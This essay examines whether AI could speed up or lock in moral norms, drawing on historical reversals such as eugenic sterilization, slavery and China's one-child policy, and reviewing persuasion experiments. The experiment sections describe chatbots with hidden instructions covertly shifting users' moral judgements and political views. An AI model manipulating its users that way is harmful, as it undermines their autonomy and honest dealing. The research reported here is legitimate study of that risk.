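China began its one-child policy in 1980, and doctors there carried out about 20 million sterilizations in 1983 alone. The government allowed some local variation, and from 1985 rural couples in Yicheng county could have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Over the next fifteen years or so, Yicheng's population grew more slowly than China's as a whole. China's 1990 census showed about 111 boys born for every 100 girls, a sign that some parents were aborting female foetuses or hiding their daughters. China kept the one-child rule until the end of 2015.

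The international consensus changed in 1994, when 179 governments at another United Nations conference, in Cairo, adopted a programme that rejected coercion and put women's health, education and freedom to choose ahead of population targets. Women's organizations had spent years preparing for the conference and had won allies inside the population agencies. They were also helped by birth rates that were already falling in much of Asia and Latin America, and by the absence of famine on the scale Ehrlich predicted. India dropped its national targets for contraception in 1996, though state governments continued to run mass sterilization camps. China adopted the programme but kept its one-child policy for another 21 years.

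### What the reversals depended on

| Norm or policy | Start | An early warning | Reversal | Years from start to reversal | Years from warning to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenic sterilization | 1907 | Neurologists' report, 1936 | State repeals, mostly 1965–1983 | 58–76 | 29–47 |
| National Prohibition | 1920 | Poisonings in New York, 1926 | 1933 | 14 | 7 |
| India's coercive campaign | 1976 | Violent protests, 1976 | 1977 | About 1 | Less than 1 |
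| International population targets | 1969 | Dissent at Bucharest, 1974 | 1994 | 25 | 20 |
| China's one-child policy | 1980 | Census, 1990 | End of 2015 | 35 | 25 |

Dating the warning takes some judgement. Families were fighting sterilization well before 1936, so the delay is longer if their objections count as a warning.

The argument about AI assumes that mistakes become easier to correct when some communities hold out against a consensus. These cases only partly support that assumption. Sixteen American states never passed a sterilization law, so anyone could have checked whether the "unfit" were multiplying there, as eugenicists predicted. Yet neither Cohen nor Stern describes such a comparison as a reason for repeal. The comparison would have been hard to make, because eugenicists predicted effects over several generations and some states without a sterilization law practiced eugenics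 in other ways. Stern notes that Illinois, for example, confined people to institutions to keep them from having children. In China, the results from Yicheng gave demographers a good argument, but the government took a long time to act on it.

Places that held out against sterilization protected their residents and kept a tradition of dissent alive. Catholics opposed sterilization mainly because of a belief about human worth that no result from California could have changed. Zollman's model suggests that such stubbornness is useful because someone has to keep an option open when the evidence seems to favour the majority. But it doesn't make the stubborn people right. Catholic theologians opposed contraception on much the same grounds, and many people who admire their opposition to sterilization reject their opposition to contraception.

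Evidence against sterilization had less effect than one might hope. The neurologists' report undermined lawmakers' stated reason for it 29 years before the main wave of repeals began. But institutions had other reasons to continue, such as saving money or making patients easier to release, and Utah's lawmakers wrote one of these into the law. Whether evidence will end a norm therefore depends partly on how else the people who enforce it benefit from it.

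The effect of victims' testimony depended on whether the victims had any power. In India, doctors sterilized about one person in 75 in a single year, and those people had relatives and votes. American states sterilized far fewer people over seven decades, mostly poor people in institutions, where officials could ignore them. In California, only one survivor of the old institutions, Charlie Follett, spoke publicly about being sterilized, which happened in 1945, when he was 15. Victims' testimony did much to bring about the apologies and payments in North Carolina and Virginia, but these came long after the laws were gone.

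Organized opposition seems to have been important in almost every case. China may be the exception. The state allowed little organized opposition there, and reversal came after the government itself started to worry about an ageing population.

Outside shocks are the least reliable of these causes, because a crisis that helps correct one mistake may make another worse. The Depression helped to end Prohibition because governments wanted the revenue from alcohol. But Stern finds that it also encouraged new sterilization laws, especially in the South, because states wanted to spend less on institutions. The number of sterilizations rose after the war, even though the discovery of Nazi crimes should have been an even greater shock to American eugenics.

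Reversing a law is also easier than reversing a norm. After the repeal of Prohibition, Americans took about a decade to return to their old level of drinking. China's births fell from about 18 million in 2016, the first year after the one-child policy, to about 9 million in 2023. There were fewer women of childbearing age by then, and children had become expensive, but many couples had also come to regard one child as normal. This partly supports premise 4, since the government could quickly end the policy but not the habits that had formed under it.

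However, India's campaign was the most sudden in the table and also the quickest to end, so fast changes are not always the hardest to undo. Perhaps it ended quickly partly because adults in India in 1977 remembered life before the campaign and could compare the two without looking to a neighbouring country. When a norm lasts for decades, fewer people can make that comparison, because many of those who remembered the alternative have died.

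### The trouble with choosing failures

These cases were selected because they are famous failures, so they cannot show that rapid moral change usually goes wrong. Suppose a country went through 100 rapid moral changes and 100 slow ones, and 10 in each group turned out to be mistakes. A historian who studied only the rapid mistakes would have ten alarming examples, even though slow changes failed just as often. To find out whether speed matters, someone would need to list rapid and slow changes without knowing how they turned out, then count the failures in each group. No such list seems to exist. Slow-moving norms can be terrible too, as foot-binding and slavery were.

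The cases are more useful for the narrower question of how long a society takes to correct a mistake. Even here, the choice of cases distorts the picture, though in the other direction. The table can include only mistakes that people have recognised and reversed, so it leaves out any norm that is doing harm today without anyone noticing. The true delays could therefore be longer than those in the table, by an unknown amount.

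These campaigns also relied on force, and a chatbot that influences its users' moral views does not. Force makes a mistaken norm more harmful, but it also makes the mistake easier to identify. India's voters knew which government had carried out the sterilizations and could vote it out, and California's lawmakers had a specific statute to repeal. When people have changed their minds through thousands of private conversations, they may have no law to repeal or official to blame, and may not even know that anything influenced them. But they are still free to change their minds back, whereas a patient sterilized at a Californian institution in 1935 could not undo the operation.

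### A rapid change that has largely held

American acceptance of same-sex marriage is a useful comparison because it grew quickly and has not collapsed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought such marriages should be legally valid rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022. The law changed faster than opinion. States began to recognise same-sex marriages in the early 2000s, and the Supreme Court extended recognition to the whole country about twelve years later, in 2015.

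Even this, one of the best-known rapid moral changes in recent American history, was slow compared with the fast case in the previous section's model. The odds of support grew by about 7.5 percent a year, slightly more slowly than the odds of front sleeping grew in England. In the model's fast case, the odds grow more than ten times as fast, so if AI did spread a norm at that rate, this change would barely be a precedent for it.

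Opponents of same-sex marriage included most conservative churches, and they could organize, vote and go to court throughout. Some predicted that it would weaken marriage among other couples. Researchers could test this because states legalized same-sex marriage at different times. A 2024 RAND Corporation review found no sign of such harm in marriage or divorce rates. Other opponents believe that marriage is by nature a union of a man and a woman, and comparing states cannot settle whether they are right.

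Gallup put support at 65 percent in May 2026, six points below its peak. The poll surveyed about a thousand people and had a margin of error of four points, so a six-point fall between two such polls is only just large enough to rule out chance. But support has edged down every year since 2023. Most of the fall is among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent. Support among Democrats did not change.

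Other polls differ. PRRI's *LGBTQ Rights Across All 50 States* found that half of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2024, up from 35 percent ten years earlier. In July 2026, Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%, Down From 71% Peak* reported a much steeper national decline. However, 13 percent of respondents in that poll answered "not sure", while only 3 percent gave no opinion in Gallup's, so the two polls' support figures are not comparable.

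The decline is so concentrated among Republicans that it seems more likely to reflect people following their political leaders than people discovering an error in the norm. Gallup notes that it came while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes. It could still be an error signal if Republicans changed their minds after seeing the norm do harm, but a poll can show falling support without showing what people have learned about the norm.

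The decline may not last either. Gallup's (2026) tables for the poll show support at 78 percent among adults under 35 and 52 percent among those 55 and over. Unless younger people change their views as they age, support should rise again as they replace older generations.

The consensus on same-sex marriage could still be reversed. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently introduced bills calling for a ban. Most of the bills made little progress, and a similar number of states have considered measures to protect same-sex marriage. In 2025, the Supreme Court turned away an appeal against its 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide. More than 800,000 same-sex couples are married, so many families would have a direct stake in any attempt to undo that decision.

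This case shows that a moral norm can spread within a generation and keep majority support despite constant open opposition, so rapid moral change doesn't always collapse. But eleven years is too short a test to show that the norm is right. Eleven years after *Buck v. Bell*, compulsory sterilization was legal in most American states, and Georgia had passed its law only the year before.

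## What does slow correction cost, and who bears it?

Slavery is the hardest case for anyone who trusts slow trial and error to catch moral mistakes. People owned other people for thousands of years, on several continents and under many different laws. The process that Burke and Hayek trusted did not end slavery, despite all that time and variety.

One reason slavery was corrected so slowly is that it enriched the people who enforced it. Emmer's *The Big Disappointment* describes Caribbean plantations after 1760 as successful businesses that kept trying new machinery and crops, and the 1790s were a boom decade for sugar. Slavery was one of the most harmful mistakes in history, but it did not clearly threaten the survival of the societies that enforced it, so a process that removes norms when they weaken a society had little to act on.

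Organized opposition worked much faster. Quakers sent the British Parliament its first abolitionist petition in 1783. Parliament banned the slave trade 24 years later and began to free the slaves in 1834. The change came through a national campaign, slave revolts and Acts of Parliament, not through slaveholding societies dying out or copying their neighbours. A defender of slow trial could reply that variety still helped, because the Quakers were a small community with an unusual norm.

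Slavery doesn't show that fast moral change is safe, though, because people can adopt a terrible norm quickly and then take centuries to give it up. The race-based slavery that Europeans set up in the Americas was itself an innovation. The historian Seymour Drescher, whose work Guelzo reviews in *Free to Do What?*, observes that it expanded almost without effort, even though Europeans were repelled by the idea of enslaving one another.

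### Fifteen years of "gradually"

In April 1792 William Wilberforce asked the House of Commons to abolish the slave trade immediately. The home secretary, Henry Dundas, proposed adding the word "gradually", and the amended motion passed by 230 votes to 85. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. *Henry Dundas* (Mullen, 2021) reports that British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans across the Atlantic from 1793 onwards, or around 40,000 for each year of delay.

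The people on the ships suffered from this delay whoever caused it, but historians disagree about how much of it was Dundas's fault. Mullen thinks he was a major cause. Tom Devine, a historian of Scotland, now thinks that nobody could have ended the trade in the 1790s. Devine's view has some support, since the Commons had rejected immediate abolition by 163 to 88 only a year earlier.

The best reason to delay a reform is to learn what it will do, but Parliament used these years poorly for that purpose. It banned no part of the trade until 1806, so nobody could see how a partial ban worked. Dundas proposed an end date of 1800, but he wanted the colonial assemblies to agree, and planters controlled the most important ones. Meanwhile, planters and merchants organized to defend the trade. In 1792–93 they spent over £2,000, twice what the abolitionists spent.

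Something similar happened in American schools. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and a year later told districts to comply "with all deliberate speed". *All Deliberate Speed*, an article on the phrase, suggests that the judges wanted to give white Southerners time to adjust, and reports that Southern politicians used the time to organize defiance. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Public Education* (1964) found that after ten years only 1.2 percent of Black pupils in the eleven former Confederate states went to school with white pupils, compared with 54.8 percent in the border states.

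So for much of that decade, officials in Alabama could have compared their schools with mixed schools in Kentucky or Maryland, but many did not want to learn from the comparison. When Birmingham finally admitted a few Black pupils to white schools in September 1963, the governor sent state troopers to turn them away.

In June 1964 a federal appeals court told Birmingham to desegregate its elementary schools by at least one grade a year, starting with first grade that September. A Black child who entered second grade that month could have stayed one grade ahead of the plan until seventh grade, so the gradual schedule might have changed nothing for that child. In 1969 the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned "all deliberate speed" and ordered districts to end separate school systems at once.

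### Who decides how long to wait?

In April 1963, Martin Luther King wrote *Letter From a Birmingham Jail* to answer white clergymen who had called his protests untimely. He wrote that for Black Americans "Wait" had almost always meant "Never" (King, 1963). His recent example was an agreement from the previous September, when local merchants promised to remove humiliating racial signs from their stores and Black leaders agreed to stop demonstrating. A few signs came down briefly, and the rest stayed up.

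King also rejected the idea that time cures injustice by itself. He argued that time is neutral, and that people who wanted to keep segregation had used it better than people who wanted to end it. He thought that no gain in civil rights had come without legal and nonviolent pressure. His argument is a serious problem for Hayek's theory, in which bad norms die out without anyone campaigning against them.

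King accepted some delay. He and his colleagues twice postponed their protests to avoid disrupting the city's election for mayor. But he objected to the white moderate who "believes he can set the timetable for another man's freedom". The people who advised patience did not have to tell their children that an amusement park was closed to them. King also pointed out that Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting, so they had no part in making the laws they were supposed to obey while they waited.

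Slow correction is unfair as well as harmful, because the people a norm harms most are often the people whose complaints count least. Sometimes the norm itself is why their complaints count less. In 1837 the US House of Representatives resolved to set aside every petition about slavery without debating, printing or reading it, according to the National Archives' *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*. That February John Quincy Adams, a former president and then a congressman, asked whether the House would accept a petition from 22 people who said they were slaves, as Readex's *An Engine of the Most Diabolical Oppression* recounts. Within five days congressmen were debating a resolution that slaves had no right to petition. The House kept its gag rule until 1844.

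Testimony is one of the main ways a society learns that a moral norm is wrong, but lawmakers had a rule against hearing testimony about slavery. Anyone relying on the records of Congress would have undercounted the complaints.

Emancipation did not fully solve this problem. Gabriel (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book on how Americans viewed British emancipation, explains that American abolitionists judged its success mainly by whether freed people worked hard and showed moral and religious improvement. Few people recorded what freed people had hoped for. Emmer adds that planters and officials kept far better statistics on slaves than on free workers. Once freed people moved off the plantations, there were no figures for their births, deaths or incomes. Emmer nevertheless concludes that their living standards and life expectancy fell. That may be true, but by his own account the evidence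 is indirect.

The transition also burdened the people who had already suffered most. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, while most of the freed people were forced to keep working under the planters' control as "apprentices" until 1838.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Slavery and segregation had open opponents, but in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Williams (2015) argues that there are probably other wrongs on a similar scale that people do not yet recognize. He argues first from history. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had given up human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Nearly every past society had moral blind spots, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first without any.

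His second argument uses probability. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that each of fifteen current practices is not a moral catastrophe, and that the fifteen judgements are independent. The chance that all fifteen are right is

*0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46*

So it is more likely than not that at least one of the fifteen practices is catastrophic. Williams thinks the true odds are worse, because a complete list would be much longer.

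Keeping existing norms may not be the cautious choice. Williams notes that a country might be fighting too many foreign wars or too few, and punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently. Continuing last year's policies does not protect it from these mistakes.

However, the same arithmetic applies to new norms. If a society adopted fifteen new norms and was 95 percent sure of each, it would probably have adopted at least one bad one. Williams accepts that random changes are as likely to make things worse as better, so he does not recommend adopting new norms as fast as possible. He wants societies to make faster intellectual progress, so that they find their mistakes sooner, and to stay flexible enough to act on what they find.

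Williams uses "flexibility" to mean things like saving money to pay for a transition and writing laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to keep them. He cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to prevent the Civil War, as an example of what to avoid. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and later generations could not have amended the Constitution to restore that power. Williams also criticizes putting Prohibition in the Constitution, because people who had seen its effects then needed a supermajority to end it.

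Like Williams, O'Hara wants changes to be reversible, but he puts the burden of proof on the innovator. Williams thinks something in the present arrangement is probably already doing terrible harm. If so, every year of caution also harms people.

### When is it worth waiting?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a new norm is bad with probability *p*, and a trial of *T* years will show whether it is. If everyone has already adopted a bad norm, reversing it takes another *R* years. Suppose also that a good norm does as much good each year as a bad one does harm.

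If people adopt the norm immediately and it is good, they gain *T* years of benefit that they would have missed by waiting. If it is bad, they suffer *T* + *R* years of harm that they would have avoided. Immediate adoption is therefore better on average when

*(1 − p)T > p(T + R)*

Take a norm with a 20 percent chance of being bad and a trial of ten years. If reversal takes 20 years, immediate adoption wins, with an expected 8 years of benefit against 6 of harm. If reversal takes 40 years, it loses, by 8 to 10. The break-even point is a reversal time of 30 years. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even point for other norms:

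*R = T(1 − 2p)/p*

| Chance that the norm is bad | Longest reversal time at which immediate adoption still wins (ten-year trial) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80 years |
| 20% | 30 years |
| 30% | 13 years |
| 40% | 5 years |
| 50% | None |

So for a norm that will probably turn out well, the decision depends mostly on how easily people can undo it. The repeal of Prohibition came well within the 30-year threshold. Many sterilization laws took longer to repeal, and for people who had already been sterilized, *R* is effectively infinite.

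The calculation assumes that people learn the truth after *T* years whether they wait or not. But if everyone adopts the norm at once, there is no comparison group, and the harm may take longer to identify. If it takes another 15 years, and reversal takes 20, the expected harm rises from 6 years to 9, and waiting becomes the better choice. AI could therefore weaken the case for immediate adoption by spreading a norm to everyone at once, even if the norm is no more likely to be bad.

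The result depends just as much on the assumption that benefit and harm are equal. If the benefit is twice as large as the harm, immediate adoption still comes out ahead, 16 to 10, even when reversal takes 40 years. Ending slavery is a far more extreme case, because the benefit to each freed person was enormous.

The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses. Imagine that a good norm would give a tenth of the population nine units of benefit each per year, while a bad one would take one unit each from everyone else. The totals are equal, as the formula requires. But the majority, who are roughly in the position of King's white moderate, can only lose from acting quickly, so they would vote to wait even if the norm were easy to reverse.

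### How conservatives can respond

A conservative can accept much of this as an attack on inaction, which Burke never recommended. Around 1780, years before any organized campaign, Burke drafted a plan to end both the slave trade and slavery. He sent it to Dundas a week after the 1792 vote. In the covering letter to *Sketch of the Negro Code*, he warned that gradual abolition differs from abolition in the remote future. He dismissed the West Indian assemblies' reforms as "arrant trifling" because they had no means of enforcement. His own plan limited how many people a ship could carry, put inspectors and naval ships on the African coast, and provided for slaves to gain their freedom in stages. Parliament would correct the plan as it saw the results.

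Burke wanted to go slowly for practical reasons. He thought planters would find some way to buy slaves as long as slavery continued, and that an illegal trade would be harder to reform than a legal one. He was partly right. Arniston House's *Henry Dundas and Abolition* (2021), a defence of Dundas, notes that slave traders carried on illegally for another two decades after 1807. It also argues that a gradual approach would have worked better than the abolitionists' campaign, but this can't be checked because nobody tried Burke's plan.

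Burke's plan is weakest on who would judge the results. He wrote that slavery had crippled the minds of slaves so badly that "every thing must be done for them". Lawmakers in London would learn from experience, but they would have little reason to ask the slaves about theirs. Burke also believed that humanity would gain more from keeping and regulating the slave trade and slavery than from abolishing either. His plan set no final date. Gradual reform need not mean inaction, but according to Smith, in *Edmund Burke's Negro Code*, nobody ever introduced Burke's plan in Parliament, and it was not printed until fifteen years after his death.

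Conservatives have a better argument, which rests on the difference between a known wrong and an untested replacement. Someone can be certain that slavery is wrong and still have no idea what will happen to a sugar colony without it. Guelzo's main theme is that the emancipators could not predict the results. They did not expect sugar output to fall as it did, and by the 1850s other slaveholding societies were citing British emancipation as a failure. A conservative can argue that people should stop a known wrong at once and experiment carefully with what comes next.

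The argument for slow trial withstands King's criticism of delay better than it might seem to, because it concerns norms whose effects people cannot foresee. Dundas said that the slave trade ought not to continue, and King's white moderates told him that they shared his goal. They had already decided that the existing norm was wrong, so the argument does not support their delay.

The same reform can look like the end of a known wrong to one person and an untested experiment to another. Emancipation ended a wrong that an enslaved worker in Jamaica had known all her life, but Edward Stanley, the minister who introduced the plan to Parliament in 1833, called it a "mighty experiment". Parliament had consulted the planters, but not the slaves, about how quickly slavery should end. Apprenticeship was supposed to make the experiment safer, but it mainly protected the planters' supply of labour,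 and freed people resented it so much that it became the target of a new campaign.

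## Can conversations with AI change people's moral views?

AI can spread a moral norm through conversation only if it changes what people think is right and the change lasts long enough for them to act on it or pass it on. Researchers have run many experiments on AI persuasion, but most measure opinions about policies or candidates, and only a few measure moral views directly.

### Chatbots with instructions to change moral views

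The most direct test is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the ratings. It argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above the middle of the scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it. Each person also discussed four other acts with a second chatbot, which kept the conversation away from morals.

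Where people had judged harshly, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where they had been lenient, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to these figures. Average ratings of the other four acts barely changed. People found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

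The study by Teng and colleagues shows that the effect lasted for two weeks, but does not establish that it grew. They describe it as growing because of Cohen's d, which measures a change relative to how much people's scores vary. It ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 straight after the conversation and from about 1.0 to just over 2 at the follow-up. But the ratings themselves did not differ significantly between those two times.

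The design makes even that result a little uncertain. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to move towards the middle, because some of them were extreme by chance. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle too, so this drift could look like persuasion. The steady average for the other four acts doesn't rule this out, because it mixed high and low ratings, whose movements would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further checks did rule it out. However, the neutral conversations gave people no reason to reconsider the acts, so some of the change may have come from thinking about them again.

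The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, although punishment helps keep a norm in place.

In November 2024, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to about six exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-4o or to no conversation (*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, 2026). The chatbot argued for transgender rights and fitted its arguments to the values each person had ranked highly in a questionnaire, such as fairness, loyalty or purity. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure.

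Most of this effect had faded by the follow-up, which took place one week after the conversation according to the 2026 paper by Crabtree and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*. *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?*, a December 2024 draft of that paper, described the follow-up as several weeks after the conversation. In an earlier experiment, doorstep conversations with human canvassers reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

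About 12 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5 percent of the others. If those who left disliked the chatbot's message, the original effect would look larger than it was. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and got consistent results.

### Better than human experts, for a while

Newer models are very good at changing political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations with an AI model or a human. In three of the experiments, the AI or the human argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, chose the proposals themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

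AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while human debaters moved them by about 8 and professional canvassers by about 7. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. It is unclear how well supplying information would work on a moral question where people agree about the facts but disagree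 about values.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect on donations did not last either. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised the average gift by 21 pence. When they received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

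Other experiments had different results for how long AI's influence lasts. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that AI reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and that the effect persisted for a month. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also reports a reduction after a single conversation, but the effect had disappeared by a follow-up more than two weeks later.

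*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether a chatbot could make some people surer of their political views and others less sure. The chatbot succeeded only in making people less sure, and this effect lasted for up to 21 days. If moral views behave the same way, chatbots may be better at making people doubt an old norm than at strengthening their belief in a new one.

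Conversation may not be essential to AI's influence. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and finds no clear advantage for a conversation over a single generic message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

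### When the chatbot isn't trying to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about a family quarrel or a job offer are using one that hasn't been instructed to change their moral views. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether such conversations still affect people's values. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay.

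Participants worked through their first and last dilemmas without AI. Before writing about the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about what matters to them.

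Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. This was mainly because they rated personal success and status higher; they did not report caring much less about others.

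The difference had gone by the time participants finished the next dilemma, which took about six minutes. The conversation had probably changed which values they were thinking about more than which values they held. But people often consult a chatbot just before they decide something, and a shift that lasts only a few minutes could affect that decision. Participants also reused words and ideas from their conversations in the advice they wrote, which could influence the person receiving it.

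All three companies' models moved people in nearly the same direction, which could make people's values more uniform. But Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in which values people ranked highest. The one sign of narrowing was that, by the last dilemma, people who had talked to a model differed less from one another in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

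Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to everyday conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

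Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. The 21-point effect would probably also partly fade. If it faded as much as AI's effect did in the British experiments, about three points would remain after ten months.

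With a sample of this size, a shift of one point in eight weeks is hard to distinguish from no change, and the experiment gives no reason to think the shift would continue. If it did continue at that rate, opinion would move by 6.5 points in a year, almost four times as fast as American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1996 and 2022.

The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. The moral chatbot in Hong Kong did much the same. These experiments measure how easily people's views move, but a norm spreads only if most people move the same way. A chatbot that defaulted to the same moral view with everyone could cause such a shift even if it influenced each person only slightly. Chatbots that mostly agree with their users wouldn't.

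There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no sign of AI persuading people in the real world on the scale that experiments suggest, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Both arguments are more reassuring about elections than about moral change, because AI's influence would be harder to detect in a gradual change in views on divorce or eating meat, which has no date or result to check as an election does.

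### Why the results differ

| Study | People | What the chatbot did | Change at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | 53 | Covertly argued about how immoral certain acts were | 0.5 to 1.3 points out of 9 | Still present after two weeks |
| Crabtree and colleagues | 2,877 | Argued for transgender rights | 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations | Much weaker after one week |
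| Hackenburg and colleagues | 6,923 | Argued for British policies | About 13 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| Rahman and colleagues | 200 | Helped people think about a dilemma | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Gone by the next task |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 | Covertly argued about an economic policy for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | — |

Instructions to persuade explain only part of the pattern. The chatbot with the weakest effect was told to persuade, while the three models that changed people's values were told not to recommend anything. How much attention people give a topic probably matters at least as much. The British participants typically spent 14 minutes on a single policy, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks.

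The studies also measured different things. Despite its title, the Hong Kong study measured judgements about particular acts, which are probably easier to change than the values behind them. For example, a person can decide that a manager's favouritism is less serious than she first thought and still value fairness as much as before.

The effects may have lasted for different lengths of time partly because the researchers tested them differently. After two weeks, the Hong Kong participants rated the same acts they had discussed, so they could remember the arguments or their earlier answers. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma to see whether the shift carried over. This test is harder and more relevant to moral norms, which have to guide people in situations they have not discussed.

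*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were chatting with a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing with something whose position they assumed was fixed. The paper's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might resist more on a question such as abortion.

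A warning can reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was designed to persuade them and showing its exact instructions. They were less persuaded than people without the card on all 60 British issues tested, while a simpler label made little difference. The card suits a campaign's chatbot better than a general assistant, because a model that leans towards a moral view as a result of its training may have no instruction to disclose.

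### From a changed opinion to a shared norm

None of these experiments measured whether a moral norm spread. Participants reported only their own views, advice or donations, not what they expected of other people. A woman who privately comes to think a taboo is silly may keep observing it because she expects her neighbours to disapprove if she breaks it.

People persuaded by AI may also not pass their new beliefs on to others. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise or lower belief in it. They also asked the 3,996 participants to write mock social media posts. Arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on these posts, but arguments for one had little effect,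 even though they had changed what people believed.

Later corrections reversed the false beliefs the models had created. This counts somewhat against premise 4, that reversal will not speed up as much as adoption. But the researchers knew which claims were false and could correct them immediately. A new moral norm is harder to correct because nobody yet knows whether it is a mistake.

Small changes in individuals' views can have very different effects once people influence one another. In the model of conformity described earlier, a one-percentage-point increase in support would eventually decide the outcome for a norm held by 49.5 percent of people, but would not save one held by 30 percent. An experiment that randomly assigns separate individuals cannot detect these effects. Researchers would need to randomly assign whole schools or towns, and ask people what they expect of their neighbours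 as well as what they believe.

Researchers would also need to follow people for longer. The longest follow-up here was about ten months, while Brazilian soap operas affected family size over years, in areas where neighbours were watching the same programmes. People now return to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. The later researchers start, the harder it will be to find a comparison group, because even people who never use a chatbot will hear moral opinions from friends who do.

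## Does AI make moral views more alike, or hold them in place?

People who worry about AI's effect on morals often don't distinguish between three claims: that AI speeds up moral change, that it makes everyone's views alike, and that it keeps views from changing. These claims partly conflict, since AI can't make a norm change faster and keep it fixed at the same time.

Suppose every household in Spain had owned an AI assistant in 1865, when family size was starting to fall in Barcelona but not in Bilbao. Assistants that reflected each user's values back to them would have slowed the change in Barcelona and kept Bilbao as it was. Assistants with one moral default for the whole country would have made the two cities more alike.

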